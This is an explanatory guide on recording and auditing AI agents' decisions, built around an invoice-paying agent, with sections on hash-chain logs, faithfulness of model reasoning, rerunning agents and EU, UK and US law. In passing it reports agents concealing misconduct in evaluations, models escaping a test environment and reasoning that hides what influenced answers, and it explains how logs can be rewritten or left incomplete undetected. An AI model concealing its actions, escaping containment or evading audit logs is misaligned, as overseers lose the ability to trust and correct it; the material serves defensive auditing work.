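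Hashes can also reveal the original data. The draft describes a hash as irreversible, and nobody can calculate the original from it, but somebody can guess the original and check whether the hashes match. Suppose the distributor has 2,000 suppliers and hashes only the supplier number and an amount below 5,000 euros. There are about a billion combinations, and an ordinary computer can try them all in minutes. The draft also states that hashed entries can contain personal data.

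The record also covers the distributor's own staff, including how long a clerk spends on each case. That time helps show whether she had a fair chance to catch a bad payment, but a manager could use it to rank clerks by speed, which would encourage the quick approvals that make review useless.

Detailed records can also change the work they document. A clerk who expects her manager to read every comment may write less, or settle her doubts by phone. The record would then omit the reasoning it was meant to preserve.

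Sharif recommends identifying reviewers by a pseudonym or a role. A role such as "accounts clerk" is too vague if four people share it. The distributor could give each clerk a code that only the human resources department can match to a name, and only when there is an open case. The head of accounts could still see the average time per case, which is enough to notice that the whole team is rushing.

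### Keeping some records longer than others

A company can reduce these costs by recording less, or by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. It makes more sense to keep a small core record for every payment, and to be selective about the bulky and sensitive material around it, than to keep full records only for exceptions. An exceptions-only log would omit 90% of the distributor's invoices, including the forged one, which set off no trigger.

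| Part of the record | Contents | How long | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Case and step numbers, times, versions, limit, supplier entry, checks, tool calls, result | As long as the law requires or a claim remains possible | Accounts, IT and auditors |
| Full text | What the model read and wrote, including emails and attachments | 120 days | Named investigators |
| Review details | Reviewers' codes, time per case, what the screen showed | 120 days | Human resources, for an open case |
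| Disputed cases | All of the above | Until the case closes | The people who work on the case |

These periods are illustrative, and legal minimums may override them. They should depend mainly on how long errors take to come to light. CEN's draft applies this reasoning to irreversible harm by requiring the provider's logs to last until somebody can identify and attribute the harm. The disputed payment came to light after 28 days. If the distributor had deleted full text after 30 days, the head of accounts would have had two days to save it. A supplier that checks its accounts once a quarter could take more than 90 days to notice a problem, so the table gives 120.

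VDE reports that the 2025 ISO/IEC draft likewise does not call for companies to keep all logs indefinitely. Outsiders may access logs under the draft only if they have permission and can store the data securely and delete it when they no longer need it. The distributor would have to meet such conditions to obtain the document company's entries, so it should agree on them with the company before any dispute.

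Opening a case should automatically suspend deletion of everything linked to the case number. But the distributor's software can do this only for its own records. If the document company deletes its logs after 30 days, the head of accounts has to notify the company as soon as the supplier complains, and the contract has to require it to keep the entries.

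## Whether the record can be trusted

The record of payment P-110347 has an entry in every field, but it could still mislead the head of accounts. Somebody may have changed it since November. If it includes the agent's explanation, that explanation may not give the real reason the agent paid. And if the IT department runs the agent again on the same invoice, the agent may do something else.

### How a hash chain works

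In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, but a toy version multiplies the previous entry's code by three, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | What it records | Previous code | Calculation | Own code |
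|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier file lists the account ending 0419 | 0 | 3 × 0 + 419 = 419 | 419 |
| 2 | Agent pays the account ending 7731 | 419 | 3 × 419 + 7,731 = 8,988 | 988 |
| 3 | Bank accepts 4,200 euros | 988 | 3 × 988 + 4,200 = 7,164 | 164 |

An employee who helped the fraudster might later want the log to show a payment to the right account. If he changes 7731 to 0419 in the second entry, its code becomes 676, but the third entry still contains 988, so anyone who recalculates the codes can see where the chain breaks. The chain also breaks if he swaps two entries or removes the second one. With a thousand possible codes, about one alteration in a thousand would go undetected. Sharif's draft uses SHA-256, a standard hash written as 64 characters, which makes an accidental match practically impossible.

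An employee who can edit the whole log can get round this. He changes the second entry, puts its new code, 676, into the third and recalculates the third entry's code, which becomes 228. The chain is then consistent again. Someone would notice the change only if they had recorded the old code, 164, where the employee could not reach it.

Deleting the latest entries is even easier. If he removes the second and third, the first is still a valid chain, and the log seems to show an agent that looked up a supplier and never paid. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs, warns of this weakness and recommends keeping the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else. Sharif's format closes each session with an entry that contains a combined hash and, ideally, a count. The draft advises storing that hash in a separate system that only accepts additions.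 Without that outside copy, the employee could write a new closing entry.

A secret key also helps, because nobody can calculate valid codes without it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a chain with a key detected all 500 attempts at tampering, 100 of each of five kinds. The attempts included edits, reordered entries and forged codes, but none of them deleted the latest entries.

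The distributor could have its payment system send the latest hash and the number of entries to its outside accountants every hour. The employee would then have less than an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed. A chain can still allow the company to delete personal data on schedule. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which the chain covers a hash of each document, so the company can erase the document and still verify the chain.

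### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, whether or not it is true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a programming tool, and made it keep false records as it worked. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

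Records can also have unintended gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls the model had made, and nothing in the records indicated a gap.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and asked three models and a panel of people to judge them. One model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered originals. Another detected 85%, but only because it flagged records so readily that it also flagged 42% of the originals. The panel, by majority vote, detected 37%.

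Comparing the log with a second one worked much better. The researchers kept the second log outside the harness, at the points where the harness calls the model and acts on the computer. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks were all in programming and the researchers made the alterations themselves, so a determined fraudster might be harder to catch.

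*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no test of an agent's log alone can safely confirm that the agent kept to the rules. Suppose the logs for two months are identical. In the first month, the agent made only the payments in the log. In the second, it also made a payment that broke the rules and left it out of the log. Any test that reads only the log must give the same result for both months. Signatures and hash chains make no difference, because a payment that was never logged does not change them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident log and states that completeness is not one of its goals, though a buyer could easily assume that a "tamper-proof" log is complete.

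The distributor already has a second record of its payments in its bank statement. A payment that appears only on the statement was left out of the log, and one that appears only in the log either failed or was never made. The distributor has no second record of the emails the agent sends or the files it opens, unless it routes them through a separate server that keeps its own log.

The agent should not be able to edit any of these logs. *aiAuthZ* puts the log on a different machine and gives the agent none of its keys. This precaution is reasonable because *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tried to conceal misconduct in OpenAI's internal evaluations.

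The same applies to approvals. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, an agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for it. The confirmation shows only that somebody's account was used to click a button in the agent's own chat window. When a clerk approves a 7,000-euro invoice, the payment system itself should therefore record her approval, along with the supplier, amount and account she approved.

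### Stated reasons and real causes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a company can store that text. It reads like an employee's account of why she made a payment. Researchers call the written reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the model.

In an influential 2025 test, Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

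Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A simpler keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that stores only the final answers would lose most of these acknowledgements.

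Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several GPT-5.6 models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that all of them still followed hints, although Anthropic had said its recent models hardly did. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most and rarely mentioned them. For most of the newest models, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning, which is also all a customer could log.

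The percentages are less certain than the general finding. Redwood could not reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1, and an older judge model rated the same reasoning as much less faithful than a newer one did. The tests also used exam questions with planted hints, which are very different from work such as processing invoices.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applications, loans and university admissions, and changed one detail at a time. On 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence gave them a minority religion. Where that sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it rejected an applicant because of the ratio of debt to income, then approved the same applicant because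 good credit outweighed the same ratio, and either explanation would look sensible on its own in a file. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) similarly found that when models gave opposite answers to the same question, their reasoning was almost as similar as when the answers agreed, though GPT-4o was an exception.

There is still a case for keeping the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. An agent that has to reconcile a bill with two partial deliveries probably needs to write out the sums, so its text is likely to show any mistakes in them. But as Arcuschin and colleagues point out, necessary reasoning can still leave out something that influenced the answer. Newer models' reasoning will not necessarily be easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview*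 (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading it.

### Checking an explanation

The agent's explanation is therefore only one piece of evidence. If the agent wrote that the account on invoice 6618 matched the supplier file, a reviewer can disprove it by comparing the two account numbers in the record. But the lookup entry shows only that the agent received the right number, not that the number affected its decision. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that agents sometimes still acted when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence.

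A better way to find the cause is to change one input and run the agent again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this method for language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, described a line of code wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. The code used the names "max" and "min" for numbers that were not limits. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the names had evidently caused most of the errors. A full investigation of five to 15 such edits cost about one to two dollars.

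The distributor could test the forged invoice the same way, after disconnecting the payment tool. Suppose the agent tries to pay the fraudster in 27 of 30 runs with the original invoice, but in only 3 of 30 when the IT department removes the supplier's logo. The logo then clearly matters, whereas a fall from 27 to 24 could easily be due to chance. Each edit should change as little as possible, since a blank corner where the logo was may itself make the invoice look suspicious.

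Karvonen and colleagues expect many of their explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, and they trust the measured changes more. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped another model predict the effect of an edit better than it could from the transcript alone, so these tools cannot yet replace running the test.

### Why the agent may not repeat its decision

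Thirty runs are necessary because the same input can produce different outputs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely word.

Even then the output can vary, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In a common format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards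 may change. Some of the most advanced models do not let customers set the temperature.

A company can avoid much of this by running a model on its own computer, one request at a time and with a fixed starting point for the random choices. *Causal Agent Replay* found that a model run this way repeated its output exactly. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that small models were completely consistent on financial tasks and larger ones were less so, and it recommended small models for regulated work. But a small model may also make the same mistake every time, so the distributor's agent could repeatedly pay the wrong account.

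Rerunning the agent also gets harder with time. By December the provider may have replaced model 4.1, and the IT department may have moved on to instructions 23. The supplier file has probably changed too, at least by the addition of a warning about the fraud. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a rerun that uses live data from one that uses saved responses from the tools. A rerun with the live file shows the distributor what its agent would do with the invoice today. To learn what the agent tends to do with the information it had on 3 November, the department has to supply the saved copy of the file. It also has to decide what counts as the same result, since the agent may reach the same decision through different tool calls.

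An investigator can reconstruct a payment from the record even if the model no longer exists. Rerunning the agent only gives an estimate of how often it would make the same payment again. If it never pays the fraudster in 30 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 10%, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for samples, so those runs would not show that the log is false. The company should also save the model's original output, because it may not be able to generate it again.

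### Who can use the record

Even an accurate record may not help the person a decision harms. Suppose the agent wrongly puts a plumber's invoice for 3,000 euros on hold. The distributor can reconstruct every step, but the plumber does not know that an agent made the decision, has no case number, and gets no answer from the general accounts address.

According to Shi and DiFranzo, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) treat an automated decision as part of a process that involves people and organisations and extends before and after the decision. To make the decision reviewable, a company would have to keep evidence of that whole process. Kroll (2021) argues that records of how a system was built and run must connect to the governance purposes that make them matter. Shi and DiFranzo add that accountability requires an audience that can question, judge and demand a correction. A log can be evidence in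 that procedure but cannot replace it. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that having to give an explanation amounts to accountability only if the explanation can lead to a consequence.

The plumber doesn't need the full log, which might expose other suppliers' data. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected outsider may need to know only what action involved them, what authority was claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to get the action corrected. The distributor could put this in a short notice with the case number and the name of someone who can release the payment.

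A company might reply that few records will meet such a standard, and that an incomplete one is still useful. Zhao's analysis supports the second point. A claim about an agent becomes testable once the parties specify the rule, the period, the records and who wrote them, and how they will reach a verdict. Suppose the distributor claims that in November its agent paid only accounts listed in the supplier file. The bank statement shows 4,200 euros going to the account ending 7731, and a trustworthy history of the file shows that it never listed that account. These two records prove the claim false, even if half the month's other records are missing.

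Confirming the claim would take far more, because the distributor would need a complete bank statement and would have to match each of the month's payments to the file. If the file's history were missing for one afternoon, the verdict on that afternoon's payments would have to be "undecidable", with a note of the missing record. This would still narrow the dispute from a month to an afternoon and give the IT department something to fix. Zhao's cases are invented, and the proofs assume that the independent records are accurate, which an investigator would have to check.

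However, the distributor keeps the log, and any gap in it helps the distributor if the plumber has to prove that the agent made a mistake. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is incomplete. It seems fairest for the company that chose the agent and controls the log to bear it. The distributor could write this into its supplier contracts, for example by agreeing to release a disputed payment if it cannot produce the record of the decision within ten working days.

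## What AI and data protection laws require

If the agent wrongly puts a plumber's invoice on hold, he depends on the distributor's goodwill unless the law gives him a right to an answer, which two European Union laws could do. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose and applies most of its duties to those it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use information about people, including in decisions made by software. Many agents are not classed as high-risk under the AI Act but still come under the GDPR because they handle people's names and bank details.

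### Which agents are high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products listed in Annex I of the Act, such as lifts or medical devices, or if its intended use appears in Annex III. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Annex III does not include paying a company's suppliers.

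Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is exempt from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates personal matters such as someone's performance at work. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment of why the system qualifies. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, confirm that national authorities can ask for that assessment.

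Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on classification, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, so an employer cannot change the status of a screening agent by adding an approval button. Authorities would also assess linked agents as a whole. If one agent extracts dates and qualifications from each CV, a second scores them and a third writes the rejections, the vendor could not present the first as harmless data entry, because its output feeds the score.

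The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, which must apply the Act itself. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act's articles mean. The May text is also provisional until the Commission adopts a final version. Planning by it is still sensible, because the experiments on approval described earlier give regulators little reason to accept an approval button as a safeguard.

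### What providers build and what deployers do

The Act separates the provider, usually the vendor, from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

| Article | Who | Main duty | Start for Annex III uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 |
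| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

Article 12 sets mostly general requirements for logs. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, they must give a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system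 searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

For every other high-risk system, the provider has to decide which fields to log. Article 12 does not expressly require the version of the agent's instructions, the limit it relied on or the name of the manager who approved that limit. The better reading is that start times and error codes alone are not enough for a screening agent, because nobody could use them to tell whether a change of instructions had started to exclude older applicants. A provider could argue otherwise, so until a court or a finished technical standard settles the point, a deployer should specify the fields in its contract.

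Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

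Article 14 does not require people to approve every action in advance. Supervision, or limits combined with sample checks, could therefore satisfy it if people could intervene in time. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest part of the article, since the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed did not seem to be any more careful when they knew about incidents. A provider could satisfy the wording by putting a warning on the screen, but placing the original documents beside the agent's recommendation would probably help more.

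The deployer's duties mostly concern staff. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who has taken a course on the software but cannot reinstate a rejected applicant would not qualify. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, keep any input data it controls relevant, and stop using the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

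Each party keeps only the logs under its control. If a vendor runs the agent on its own computers, the deployer may hold almost none of them, so the contract should give the deployer a copy. The minimum retention period is six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The schedule suggested earlier for the invoice agent, which deletes the full text after 120 days, would therefore be too short for a screening agent if the text forms part of its automatic logs.

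A deployer can unintentionally become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. If the distributor's IT department gave the invoice agent a folder of CVs and told it to pick the best ten, the distributor would take on the provider's duties for design, logging and monitoring.

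Under the July amendments, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original vendor must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many vendors will presumably include this restriction in their terms, so the IT department should check for it before anybody uploads a CV.

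### When the duties start

Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the supporting standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

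The amendment postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. Summaries often describe it more broadly, as a postponement of the high-risk obligations in general, which would include incident reports. But Article 73, which covers those reports, is in Chapter IX, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* shows, and the amendment does not change its date. Article 73 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the same date. Article 72 is in the same chapter and has also applied since then.

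In practice, Article 73 probably requires very little so far. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules in Section 1 that define them have not started to apply. Article 26, which requires deployers to tell the provider about an incident, does not apply yet either. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this also exempts existing systems from Article 73. The Commission could disagree, so a provider that learns of a death or of widespread discrimination would be unwise to rely on this argument.

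The exemption for existing systems could last for years. According to the recitals, a vendor that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

This rule is hard to apply to agents. Vendors replace the underlying model several times a year and change instructions even more often, and the amendment does not specify which changes are significant. A new model that scores applicants differently should count as significant, since it is effectively a new system for the people affected, but a corrected spelling mistake in the instructions should not.

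### Reporting a serious incident

Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline for reporting the incident depends on which of these harms it caused.

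| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

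The reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose an employer discovers in March 2028 that its screening agent has been rejecting women who took maternity leave. If the employer spends ten days on an internal review before telling the provider, the provider may have only five days left to report. Article 26 requires the employer to tell the provider immediately, then the importer or seller and the authorities.

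The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Correcting the instructions and restarting the agent, an engineer's first instinct, could therefore break the law. The employer should stop the agent and preserve its model version, instructions and logs, and the vendor should report to the authorities before repairing anything.

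Incident reports normally go to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator in the country where the incident occurred. If the same company or group developed both the model and the system built on it, the provider usually reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The July amendments also let the AI Office order such a provider to retain data and documents, and let the AI Office's inspectors copy records and seal premises. National authorities still supervise most deployers.

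Guidance on these requirements is still incomplete. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the draft appears to be the latest text the Commission has published. Guidance on monitoring under Article 72 is not due until 2 September 2027, more than a year after that article began to apply.

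Article 55 gives providers of the most powerful general-purpose models separate reporting duties, which the draft guidance does not cover, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. OpenAI told the AI Office about an incident in July 2026 in which its models escaped a test environment. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider that incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be.

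### When a human decision still counts as automated

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the July amendments to the AI Act left it unchanged. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it. An organisation can take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

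An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off the software's recommendations. The Court of Justice made this harder in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A bank refused a woman credit after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. The German court in the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

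The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, the woman could not obtain an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The same gap would arise if an employer bought scores from a vendor and rejected every applicant who scored below 60.

The ruling does not fix a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a high approval rate alone would not prove carelessness. European data protection authorities offer a better test in guidelines that predate the ruling. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. These guidelines are not binding, but courts have reasoned similarly. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that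 Uber had used automated means to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber pointed to employees who had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

Before a dispute arises, an employer can gather evidence on whether the recruiter makes the decisions. It could add some strong applications to those the agent recommends rejecting, as the distributor could plant false invoices, and count how often she overrules the agent. If she does so for only two of 20, the employer will struggle to argue that the decisions are hers.

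### What explanation the person can demand

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The credit company gave her little information and claimed its method was a trade secret.

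The court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the information to the authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

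This affects what a company has to record, because the agent's own explanation is a poor basis for an answer under Article 15. Changing one input and running the agent again, as described earlier, comes much closer to what the court suggested. An employer could tell an applicant that the agent shortlisted her in 4 of 30 runs with her actual CV, and in 28 of 30 with two more years of experience. The test works only with the model that made the decision, so if the vendor plans to retire that model, the employer should test a selection of cases beforehand.

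Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies to decisions that are not solely automated, so it can help a job applicant even if a recruiter read their file. But like Article 73, it is in Chapter IX, so there is the same uncertainty about when it will apply in practice.

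### Britain, California and Colorado

Outside the EU, the rules differ mainly in whether they prohibit automated decisions or allow them with conditions.

| Place | Approach to significant automated decisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU (GDPR) | Prohibited, with exceptions for contract, law and explicit consent | Applies since 2018 |
| United Kingdom | Generally allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data | Applies since February 2026 |
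| California | Allowed with notice, access to information, and a right to opt out or appeal | Main duties apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado (2024 law) | Allowed with reasonable care, notice, reasons and an appeal | Postponed in 2025 to 30 June 2026; lawmakers then debated a replacement |

Britain kept the GDPR's wording when it left the EU, then loosened the rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation can now make most significant decisions by software alone, provided that it informs people, lets them respond and gives them access to a human reviewer. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so an employer whose reviewer is careless must provide these safeguards but has not necessarily broken a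 prohibition.

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement more precisely. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that cannot show all of this counts as using automated decision-making technology. If it does so for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, it must meet the duties in the table. The opt-out has exceptions, including one for some hiring tools.

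California employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with a minimum of six months under the AI Act. If an employer that recruits in both California and the EU applied the four-year period everywhere, the GDPR would require it to justify keeping European applicants' data for that long.

Colorado's 2024 law reaches further in one respect. It covers any AI system that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision, even if a person makes the final choice, so an employer could not avoid it by adding a reviewer. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 and later debated a narrower text. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Employers in Colorado should therefore check the current statute before relying on any description of the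 2024 version.

### A proposed federal power to shut models down

No equivalent federal law governs how American companies oversee their agents. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful models to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down those models. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

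Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model, and that a company defying a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day. The distributor would have no duties under the bill. But if the government shut down the model behind its agent, the agent would immediately stop paying suppliers, so the shutdown plan described earlier should also cover shutdowns ordered by someone else.

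The bill had not passed by early August, when Lieu, one of its sponsors, urged Congress to pass it within the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu's co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, had earlier introduced a separate bill that would require developers to report safety incidents (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026).

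### The organisation answers for its system

A company can owe money for its agent's mistakes even where no AI law applies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

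The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The correct policy appeared elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part to trust. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

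The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, so the case suggests how judges are likely to reason but does not settle the law. Its reasoning is still persuasive, because the airline chose the chatbot, put it in front of customers and could have tested it, while the passenger could do none of these things. He won partly because he had kept a screenshot of the conversation. By the same reasoning, the distributor cannot tell an unpaid supplier to take the matter up with the agent. The distributor may be able to recover its losses from the vendor, depending on their contract.

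### The invoice agent and the hiring agent

The distributor's invoice agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, because paying suppliers is not a listed use, but a few of the Act's duties still apply. The distributor must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the July amendments make clear that it does not have to guarantee any particular level. If the agent emails suppliers, its provider must ensure that they know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

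The GDPR protects individuals, not companies, so it gives the plumber who works alone more protection than a packaging company. He can ask for his data in any case, but Article 22 applies only if the hold on his invoice affects him significantly. A three-day delay probably does not, but a refusal to pay 3,000 euros could threaten a small business. The distributor can avoid arguing over whether Article 22 applies by having a clerk who can release the money review any hold of more than a week on a sole trader's invoice.

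A new use could change the agent's legal class even if its software stayed the same. If the head of accounts used the agent to evaluate each clerk's performance, that would be a listed use, because Annex III covers AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers. Using it to assess a sole trader's creditworthiness before placing an order would raise the same problem. The agent's owner should therefore review its legal class whenever someone proposes a new use for its data.

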